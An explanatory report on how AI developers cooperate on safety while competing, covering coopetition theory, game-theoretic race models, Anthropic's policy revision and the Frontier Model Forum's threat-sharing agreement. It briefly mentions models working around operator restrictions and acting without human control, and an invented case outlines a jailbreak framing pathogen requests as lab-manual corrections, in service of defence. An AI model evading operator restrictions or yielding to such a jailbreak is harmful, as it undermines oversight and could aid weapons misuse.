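# How companies cooperate on AI safety while competing: partnerships, shared standards and the limits of cooperation

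## Who cooperates, on what, and what coopetition means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, engineers and computing power, but many also work together to keep AI systems from doing harm. They warn one another about attacks, test one another's models, write technical standards jointly and, more recently, have discussed a coordinated slowdown in development. Cloud providers, chip makers, security firms, publishers, hospitals, banks and insurers also take part, because they supply the developers, buy from them, or pay when a system fails.

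Business strategy researchers call it coopetition when firms cooperate on one activity while competing on others. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularized the word with their 1996 book *Co-opetition*, which applied game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to business. In *The Rules of Co-opetition*, they recall that examples were fairly rare when they wrote the book, but now count Apple and Samsung, DHL and UPS, and Ford and GM among the rivals that cooperate. They say rivals do so to save money by not doing the same work twice, to take on projects too large or too risky for one firm, or because one firm has a skill that the other will pay for.

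### Competitors and complementors

*The Added-Value Theory of Business*, published in strategy+business, argues that firms must cooperate to create value, because no firm builds a market alone, but compete over how much of it each captures. It calls a firm's natural partner in creating value a "complementor", "the opposite of a competitor", meaning a firm whose product makes another firm's product more valuable.

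Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2024), in *Symmetry and the Sixth Force*, give the distinction an exact form. It rests on a customer's willingness to pay (WTP). Products A and B are complements if

WTP(A and B together) ≥ WTP(A alone) + WTP(B alone)

and they are substitutes, the products of competitors, if the sign points the other way. Take a hospital that would pay $100,000 a year for an AI model alone and $20,000 for a secure cloud service alone, but $200,000 for the pair, because it can put patient records into the model only if the cloud service protects them. The model and the cloud service are complements. A second model, much like the first, might raise what the hospital would pay from $100,000 to only $110,000, which makes the two models substitutes.

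Complementors still compete over how to divide profits, so a firm wants its complementors to be good, cheap and easy to replace. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processors each made the other worth buying. Microsoft had no serious rival, yet Intel earned roughly as much per computer. Brandenburger and Nalebuff estimate that Microsoft could have doubled its profit if many interchangeable makers had supplied the chips.

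These ideas were not entirely new in 1996. Armstrong (1997), in *Review of Co-opetition by Adam M. Brandenburger and Barry J. Nalebuff*, noted that the book itself describes General Motors making alliances with a tyre maker and a headlight maker in 1913. He also complained that the book relied on anecdotes of success and failure instead of research. He conceded, though, that in almost three decades of teaching, none of his students had ever listed complementors among the parties a firm should consider. Both the criticism and the concession seem fair, because the vocabulary helps to sort out where each firm stands but is not evidence that a given act of cooperation benefits the firms involved.

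### One pair: Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude models for the same customers, but Google also rents Anthropic much of the computing capacity that Claude runs on. In the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed commitments to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as Google delivers it.

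Google also owns shares in Anthropic, which generally carry no vote, and its stake is projected to be 13.7% after the listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Google and Amazon both resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026).

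Google is Anthropic's supplier, investor, reseller and rival. The two firms are both "competitors" and "complementors", because these terms describe pairs of products and each firm sells several. Claude is a substitute for Gemini and a complement to Google's data centres. When a customer picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a model sale but may gain a cloud sale. Amazon is in a similar position. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade.

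These ties cause friction. When Amazon's cloud sells a Claude model, Anthropic pays for the computing and gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit, according to a filing described in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its reliance on a few partners may create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal's account of the filing, reports that the cloud firms increasingly treat Anthropic as a competitor rather than a customer, and that it has had trouble getting enough capacity from them. Selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft partly protects Anthropic by making each of them easier to replace, but the minimum payments it has promised all three weaken that protection.

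### Which harms, and on whom they fall

"AI safety" covers several kinds of harm in these arrangements. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, making a biological weapon or producing sexual images of children. A model may also act against its operators' intentions, for instance by working around a restriction they have set. It can also make mistakes in ordinary use, as when a diagnostic tool misses a tumour or a bank's system turns down people who would have repaid their loans.

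When an AI product fails in use, it mainly harms one firm and its customers. If it fails in a hospital, for example, the hospital has to answer to the patient and the supplier to the hospital, while a rival supplier may gain business. Each firm therefore has its own reason to take care. The exception is a fault in a model that many products use, which can cause the same error in unrelated hospitals and banks at the same time.

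Misuse is much more of an industry-wide problem. A criminal refused by one model can try another, so a careful developer's safeguards do limited good while a careless developer's model is available. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes the same point about voluntary safety codes, which are only as good as their weakest link. Adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs without permission, adds to the problem. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading US developers cooperate on safety and security, explained the risk to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The copy gains the rival's capabilities but not its safeguards, and once someone releases it openly, criminals of every kind can use it.

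Models that act against their operators' intentions are a mixed case. The developer of the misbehaving model takes the blame, at least at first. But developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one is some evidence that the others have it too, and a bad enough accident would probably lead to new laws for all of them.

Much of the damage falls outside the industry. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Skilled attackers used to skip such targets as not worth the effort, but automation makes them more worthwhile to attack.

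Rivals that face the same harm can do pre-competitive work, meaning work whose results they agree to share because none of them expects to win customers by owning it. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a good candidate, because it is expensive to design, it needs scarce specialists, and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of it. According to Meserole, the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. That is a substantial amount for this kind of research, but only about one twelve-thousandth of what Anthropic has promised Google for computing.

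What counts as pre-competitive work also changes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also improves the product. Skill at finding software flaws helps protect networks and sell subscriptions. Both have commercial value, so firms have less reason to share them.

### What each kind of company wants

AI developers want to learn from one another which attacks on models are under way and which safeguards have already failed elsewhere, because no firm can see all of this alone. They look to other industries for computing, customers and test cases drawn from real work.

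Cloud and chip firms want long-term purchase commitments, such as those Anthropic has made. They also want some assurance that customers won't use their hardware for crime, and cloud providers are well placed to notice who rents unusual amounts of computing power. Security companies want the strongest models before attackers have comparable ones. In return, they can tell developers how criminals use AI. Meserole cites two programs that give selected defenders this kind of access, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

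Publishers and camera makers worry that nobody will believe a genuine photograph. They want AI developers to mark what their models generate, and they need social media platforms to leave the marks in place.

Hospitals and banks take part mostly as buyers. A hospital wants proof that a model works on its own patients, and it holds the records a developer could use to test this. Banks want early warning of new frauds, such as calls in a cloned voice. They also have experience sharing information, because finance is one of the sectors that already run information sharing and analysis centres, where competitors exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Meserole urged Congress to build on such existing channels before creating new ones.

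Insurers want records of past losses because they can hardly set a price without them. Developers have reason to help insurers. According to Сизов, Anthropic warns investors that its liability for harmful AI behaviour could exceed the insurance available to it.

Most of these companies are complementors of the developers but compete with one another. A hospital usually gains when a developer's model improves, but it may lose patients to a nearby hospital that adopts the model first. Cooperation between industries therefore tends to meet less resistance than cooperation within one. Cloud firms are an exception because they also build their own models.

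### Forms of cooperation, by what a firm gives up

What most separates one form of cooperation from another is the price of joining. From the cheapest to the dearest:

1. Publishing: a firm prints its safety methods or test results for anyone to read, rivals included, and gives up only the secrecy of what it chose to print.
2. Sharing warnings: a firm tells others in confidence about an attack or a flaw, and so admits a weakness that someone could still exploit.
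3. Testing one another: a firm lets a rival probe its model and loses control over what the rival finds.
4. Common standards: firms build to the same specification, and each gives up some freedom to design its products its own way.
5. An industry body with rules: members let a body they have set up inspect and punish them, much as US brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Brookings offers as a model for AI.
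6. An agreement to slow down: firms put off training or releasing stronger models and give up time, which in a race is the thing they can least spare.

The order is only rough. A firm may lose more by publishing a serious flaw in its own product than by signing a vague standard, and an industry body that never punishes anyone puts little burden on its members.

### The main bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It is a non-profit that also admits universities, charities and media organisations. Most of its work requires little commitment from members, because it publishes guidance that they may follow or ignore.

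The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the highest level of capability. In the forum's founding announcement, *Our purpose*, the companies called for more work on safety standards and evaluations and promised a charter, an executive board and an outside advisory board. They also committed to working with existing initiatives, including the Partnership on AI (Campus Technology, 2023).

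The Frontier Model Forum's mandate, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*, is to set up a trusted channel for information between industry, civil society and government. The agreement to share warnings that followed in March 2025 is narrower because it is only between member firms. The Forum divides its work into biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and "frontier frameworks", documents that set out which safeguards a developer would need for which dangerous capabilities. It has no separate workstream for child abuse or for everyday failures in hospitals or banks.

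The Forum is funded by industry and has a policy against lobbying. US tax law groups it with trade associations, not charities. Meserole listed its six members for the subcommittee. As of June 2026, they did not include xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) or any Chinese developer.

The founding dates of the main bodies run as follows:

- 2016: Partnership on AI
- 2021: Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, in which publishers, camera makers and software firms write a standard for recording where an image came from
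- 2023: Frontier Model Forum
- 2024: Coalition for Secure AI, a group of developers, cloud providers and security companies
- 2025: Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared technical protocols for AI agents
- 2026: Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the tentative name of a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

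## Why rivals cooperate on safety, and why they stop

These bodies can do little unless companies keep spending time and money on safety even when a competitor might not. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. For AI developers, the severity of the problem depends mainly on how much they gain from moving faster and how much an accident would harm them. A small example with invented numbers shows how much these two factors matter.

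### An illustration with two firms

In a simple example, two firms sell similar AI models in a market worth $10 billion. If they develop at the same pace, each gets $5 billion. If one is faster, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. A careful firm spends $1 billion on testing its model thoroughly before release. A fast firm saves that money by skipping the tests, and gets ahead of a careful rival. The probability of a serious accident is 10% if both firms are careful, 40% if one is fast and 50% if both are. An accident costs each firm an amount L, whichever of them caused it, because customers lose confidence in both and governments pass laws that bind both.

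A firm's expected payoff is its share of the market, minus 1 if it is careful, minus the probability of an accident times L:

- Both careful: 5 − 1 − 0.1L = 4 − 0.1L each
- One fast: 8 − 0.4L for the fast firm and 2 − 1 − 0.4L = 1 − 0.4L for the careful one
- Both fast: 5 − 0.5L each

| | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 2 each | −1 each |
| One fast | fast 4, careful −3 | fast 0, careful −7 | fast −12, careful −19 |
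| Both fast | 0 each | −5 each | −20 each |

When L is 10, a firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival it gets 4 instead of 3, and against a fast rival it gets 0 instead of −3. So both firms go fast and get 0, although both could have got 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

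When L is 20, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival is careful, the firm gets 2 by being careful and 0 by being fast. If the rival is fast, it gets −7 by being careful and −5 by being fast. This is an assurance game, in which each firm is careful if it is sure enough that the other will be. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is the better choice when 2p − 7(1 − p) > −5(1 − p), or p > 1/2, so a believable promise to be careful can change what both firms do.

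When L is 50, each firm does better by taking care, whatever its rival does (−1 instead of −12, or −19 instead of −20), so the firms don't need an agreement.

L counts only the firms' own losses from an accident. At an L of about 13.3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which taking care is a firm's best choice only if it is sure enough that its rival will too. It must be at least 83% sure when L is 15, but only 17% sure when L is 30. Above 40, taking care is best whatever the rival does. If L is below 2.5, both firms are better off racing, even if the public would lose 1,000 in an accident. Neither firm then gains from cooperating, so cooperation between them won't protect anyone.

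### When the firms meet again

Developers release new models every few months, so a firm that skimps on safety has to face the same rivals again. Suppose L is 10 and each firm is careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. Let w be the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to this one. Staying careful is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). Going fast is worth 4 now and 0 in every later round. Firms therefore stay careful if w is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 1/4, which is low enough that a firm that valued the next round half as much as this one would still be careful.

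The longer a rival takes to notice, the higher w must be for cooperation to last. If the rival takes two rounds, the fast firm collects 4 twice, and w must be at least 1/2. If it takes four rounds, w must be at least 0.71. Safety effort is hard to observe from outside, since a rival sees the finished model but not the tests that its maker skipped. Vague agreements make detection even harder, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), because firms may not be able to tell whether someone has broken one.

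Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation if a firm believes that one win will end the race. A firm that puts the probability of this above 75% will go fast at L = 10 however patient it is, because it expects that there will probably be no next round. The prize would presumably also be larger than 8. Developers who expect AI models to build their own successors, each faster than the last, have some reason to believe this. Askell and colleagues add that even without one sudden leap, very fast progress may still make development resemble a game that firms play only once.

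If a firm punishes a careless rival by becoming careless itself, the probability of an accident rises to 50%. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry, and the payoffs don't include it. A better punishment would be to withhold something the rival wants, such as warnings about new attacks. Some forgiveness also helps, because a firm may mistake a rival's quick release for a careless one.

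### Insurers, customers and courts

Anyone who can raise L can change the game. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the research on collective action in AI, and de Neufville's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* sorts the proposed solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the AI community. Courts enforce the law, and insurers and customers act through markets.

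Courts raise L by awarding damages, but directing those damages at the firm at fault is far more effective. If L is 10 and a firm must pay extra damages only if it was fast, any extra amount above 6 makes care its best choice whatever the rival does. If accidents instead became more expensive for both firms alike, L would have to rise by 30 to have the same effect. Targeting damages this way is difficult, however, because somebody has to prove which firm was careless.

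A large customer, such as a bank, raises L if it cancels its contracts after an accident. It can also refuse, before any accident, to buy from a supplier that can't show test results. If such customers moved 2 of the fast firm's 8 to its careful rival, the fast firm would get 2 at L = 10. That is less than the 3 it would get by being careful, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

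Insurance can make developers more careful or less careful. An insurer that charges every developer the same premium lowers L, because the insurer pays for the accident while the developer keeps the gains from speed. Insurance gives careless firms a reason to take care only if the insurer charges them more. To do that, insurers need a way to tell careless firms from careful ones, which is why they are interested in common standards.

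Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI yet. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and sometimes the company that built it can't either. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on one firm. A company also can't pay more than it has. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing 12 has little more reason to prevent an accident that costs 50 than one that costs 12, so it may stay in the prisoner's dilemma however bad the accident would be. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure keep drug companies, which also value speed, from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the cost of failure.

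### Five factors and four strategies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they don't believe, in order to study something like a worst case. From a general table of payoffs like the one above, they derive five factors that make cooperation more likely:

| Factor | Meaning | In the example, at L = 10 |
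|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the rival will be careful | p |
| Shared upside | A good result if both are careful | 3 |
| Low exposure | Little to lose by being careful alone | −3 |
| Low advantage | Little to gain by being fast alone | 4 |
| Shared downside | A bad result if both are fast | 0 |

Trust, the factor companies most like to talk about, makes no difference in a single round at L = 10, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3. Trust begins to matter once something else changes the payoffs or the game repeats. Askell and colleagues say that trust and incentives can strengthen each other.

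Their four strategies follow from the factors:

1. Correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests are more opposed than they really are.
2. Work together on shared research problems, which produces safety methods that all can use and tells each firm what the others are doing.
3. Open more of AI development to oversight, preferably in small steps, so that no firm risks much at any one of them.
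4. Reward high standards and penalise low ones, for example through public praise, legal penalties or early access to new computing hardware.

Joint research is probably the easiest of these to agree on, but the example suggests a limit to it. If shared methods made care free, then at L = 10 each firm would get 4 when both were careful, and a firm that went fast alone would also get 4. The temptation to go fast would shrink but not disappear, because most of what a firm loses by being careful is the market share that a faster rival takes. Oversight and penalties address that more directly, though firms have more reason to resist them.

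The paper's argument assumes that the first company to market has an advantage. The paper concedes that this may be wrong, since in many industries latecomers do better by copying the leader and avoiding its mistakes. It also simplifies by assuming that companies either take care over safety or don't, and that they choose deliberately, when a company may neglect safety without realising it.

They don't want companies to solve every collective action problem, either. A price war is one too, but the customers gain from it.

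### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

Openness may not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

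A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

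- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** If a team lowers s by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε/n to the team's expected loss from disaster. These balance when s = μ/(en).
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** Then s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk in order to make up for their weakness.
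- **Every team knows every capability.** Only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters, and s = Δ/e. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be safe, but one that is barely ahead can't.

In each case s stops at 1. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, skill and enmity | Nobody knows | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
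|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| n = 2, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| n = 5, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 2, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also find, surprisingly, that the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to take extra risks, and neither does a leader that doesn't know how close its rival is. The exception, shown in the bottom row, is that when skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

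However, the case for secrecy is weaker than it looks. In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that teams didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers sell their models, and a rival can test one on the day it comes out. Only the last two columns therefore still apply, and their figures are much closer together, with neither consistently higher. Secrecy about unreleased models could still make a difference.

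Three other assumptions matter. The first is that the race has one finish and one winner. In practice, AI developers have so far overtaken one another repeatedly, which gives them a chance to reward cooperation and punish defection. The second is that every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount, although some safety work also makes a model more useful. The third is that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is too optimistic about misuse, because criminals can pick the least protected model, even if its developer is behind in the race.

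The model also covers only information about how capable each team is. A developer may hurry if it learns that a competitor is close behind, but if it learns that the competitor tests its models carefully, taking care looks like less of a disadvantage, as in the assurance game. Askell and colleagues mostly want developers to be open about how careful they are, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rivals can warn one another about attacks without revealing how far along their next models are, although it may be hard to separate the two in practice.

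### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competition for customers distorts developers' judgment of the value of care, and that joint testing and shared incident reports would help. Felstead draws on both of the papers above and on OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it is concerned about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how competition affects safety work. Measuring that would require comparing, for example, how long developers test their models when a rival has just released a strong one with how long they test at quieter times. Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy is weaker evidence than such a comparison would be, but the company gave its reasons in writing.

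Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then rules, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain kinds of serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a promise to the public not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

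That language is absent from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop most foreign governments from stealing a model. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, with regard to models that could greatly speed up research:

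- If it has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

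Anthropic promised to match careful competitors, as a firm should in an assurance game. It also promised to delay when ahead, which fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a firm with a large lead can take precautions and still win. It made no promise to delay in a close race against less careful rivals, the most dangerous situation in both the model and the two-firm example.

The company's main reason was what it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, that the political climate had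 turned against regulation, and that a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

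How much the company gave up is open to dispute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, note that the old policy already had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. That change could matter a good deal in an assurance game, where each firm bases its decisions on what it expects the others to do.

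Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. On balance, though, they preferred an open change to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and they saw value in the new requirement to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded such promises from any AI company as worthless.

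Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so in this episode competition weakened only a promise about the future. That can still do damage, because rivals will trust the next promise less. Anthropic's earlier policy had also influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had done so by 2026. These companies may now weaken their own commitments as Anthropic did.

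### A delay without an agreement

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. It used that freedom on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models.

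Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially after a weekend of rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't slow down alone, but Anthropic may have thought that its lead was big enough to allow a six-week delay, or that an accident would now harm it more than the lost time.

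*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, gives another reason a company might take care without an agreement. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and others copy them to keep up. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

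In the two-firm example, even a small recruiting effect could change a firm's choice. At L = 10, a fast firm gains only 1 over a careful one when its rival is careful, so being careful would become the better choice if the fast firm lost engineers worth more than 1 to that rival. If both firms were fast, neither would have a reputation for care to recruit with, so recruiting would give neither this incentive to be careful. Amodei's evidence is also his own account of his company's hiring. He acknowledges another difficulty, that a company has the most influence over others when it leads, but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

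## Sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities

Warning rivals about an attack usually hurts a company much less than delaying a new model, which gives those rivals time to catch up. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange such warnings. The Forum has published little about the results, so the most detailed figures on this kind of cooperation come from an older information exchange about child abuse.

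### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out what the Forum's members could tell one another. Meanwhile, the Forum tried out information sharing on material that members were publishing anyway. It helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

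Members can choose whether to send a warning, but it has to fit one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A warning might describe the attackers, their methods or the technical traces they leave.
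- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

Developers reveal little about their plans when they report a jailbreak, but reporting a worrying capability may show rivals what an unreleased model can do. A rival that learns it is behind may take more risks to catch up.

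The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its public descriptions, it doesn't explain who inside a company may open a warning, how long the company may keep it, what happens if someone breaks the rules or what the lawyers remove. Competition lawyers would normally remove prices, customers' names and launch dates, and a developer would want to keep its training methods private. Firms are still unsure what antitrust and export-control law lets them share, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance.

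The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns. For example, the recipient may test its own models, strengthen its safeguards and monitoring, plan for incidents, do safety research, or train a model on artificial examples to close a known safety gap. Every purpose must relate to safety or security, so a firm couldn't use a warning to advertise its own model as safer. Other breaches would be hard to detect, because an engineer working on a product can't forget what they have read about a rival's model.

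### How a warning might travel

An invented case shows how the agreement could work in practice:

1. A tester at firm A finds that its model will give dangerous advice about a pathogen if the request looks like a series of corrections to a laboratory manual. The tester tries this 100 times and it works 60 times.
2. Firm A starts to block the attack on its own model and checks whether the agreement covers it. It does, because the attack defeats safeguards against biological weapons. A trick that only made the model swear would not be worth sending.
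3. Firm A writes a report that explains the structure of the attack and gives a few sample prompts. It leaves out the model's dangerous answers, which other firms don't need. Its lawyers remove a customer's name and the launch date of the model.
4. Security staff at firm B try the attack on their own model, where it works 20 times out of 100.
5. Firm B writes several hundred variations of the attack and trains a filter to recognise most of them. On the variations it kept back for testing, the attack now works once in 100 attempts. Firm B also checks that microbiologists can still get answers to ordinary questions.
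6. Firm B tells firm A which variations were hardest to stop, and firm A improves its own filter.

The value of the warning depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose firm B would take 40 days to find the flaw by itself and another 10 to fix it. If firm A warns it on the first day, firm B's model is exposed for 10 days instead of 50. If firm A waits 30 days, the model is exposed for 40 days, and the warning shortens the exposure by only 10 days.

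In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes this kind of information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous, mutual and meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting follows a defined event and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, in most cases because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. Firm A only shared information, because its own tester found the flaw. If a customer had used the jailbreak to get help with a weapon, firm A would have had to stop the customer and find out what the model had revealed, which is incident response. It might also have had to report the incident to a government.

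The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a government workshop that month. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that a company doesn't create a legal duty to report by warning its rivals. Otherwise, it argues, companies would share less. It also thinks voluntary channels are better for sharing near misses. Both arguments are plausible, but they also suit the companies. A regulator that hears only about serious incidents can't tell how often developers come close to one.

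### What the Forum has disclosed

In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used what they shared to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

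Neither document shows how many warnings members shared, how long the warnings took to arrive or whether all six members contributed. Neither gives an example of a flaw that a firm fixed because of a warning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the exchange prevents serious harm or hardly any.

Companies have some good reasons for discretion. The consultancy BSR, which assessed the human rights risks of the child abuse exchange, warned that openness could help criminals manipulate such a system. It could also expose companies to legal scrutiny and so discourage them from taking part. BSR suggested telling a select group more than the public. However, an annual count of warnings and the typical delay before a fix would be almost useless to an attacker.

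### The distillation case

The most specific account of the Forum's channel in use comes from journalists. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors.

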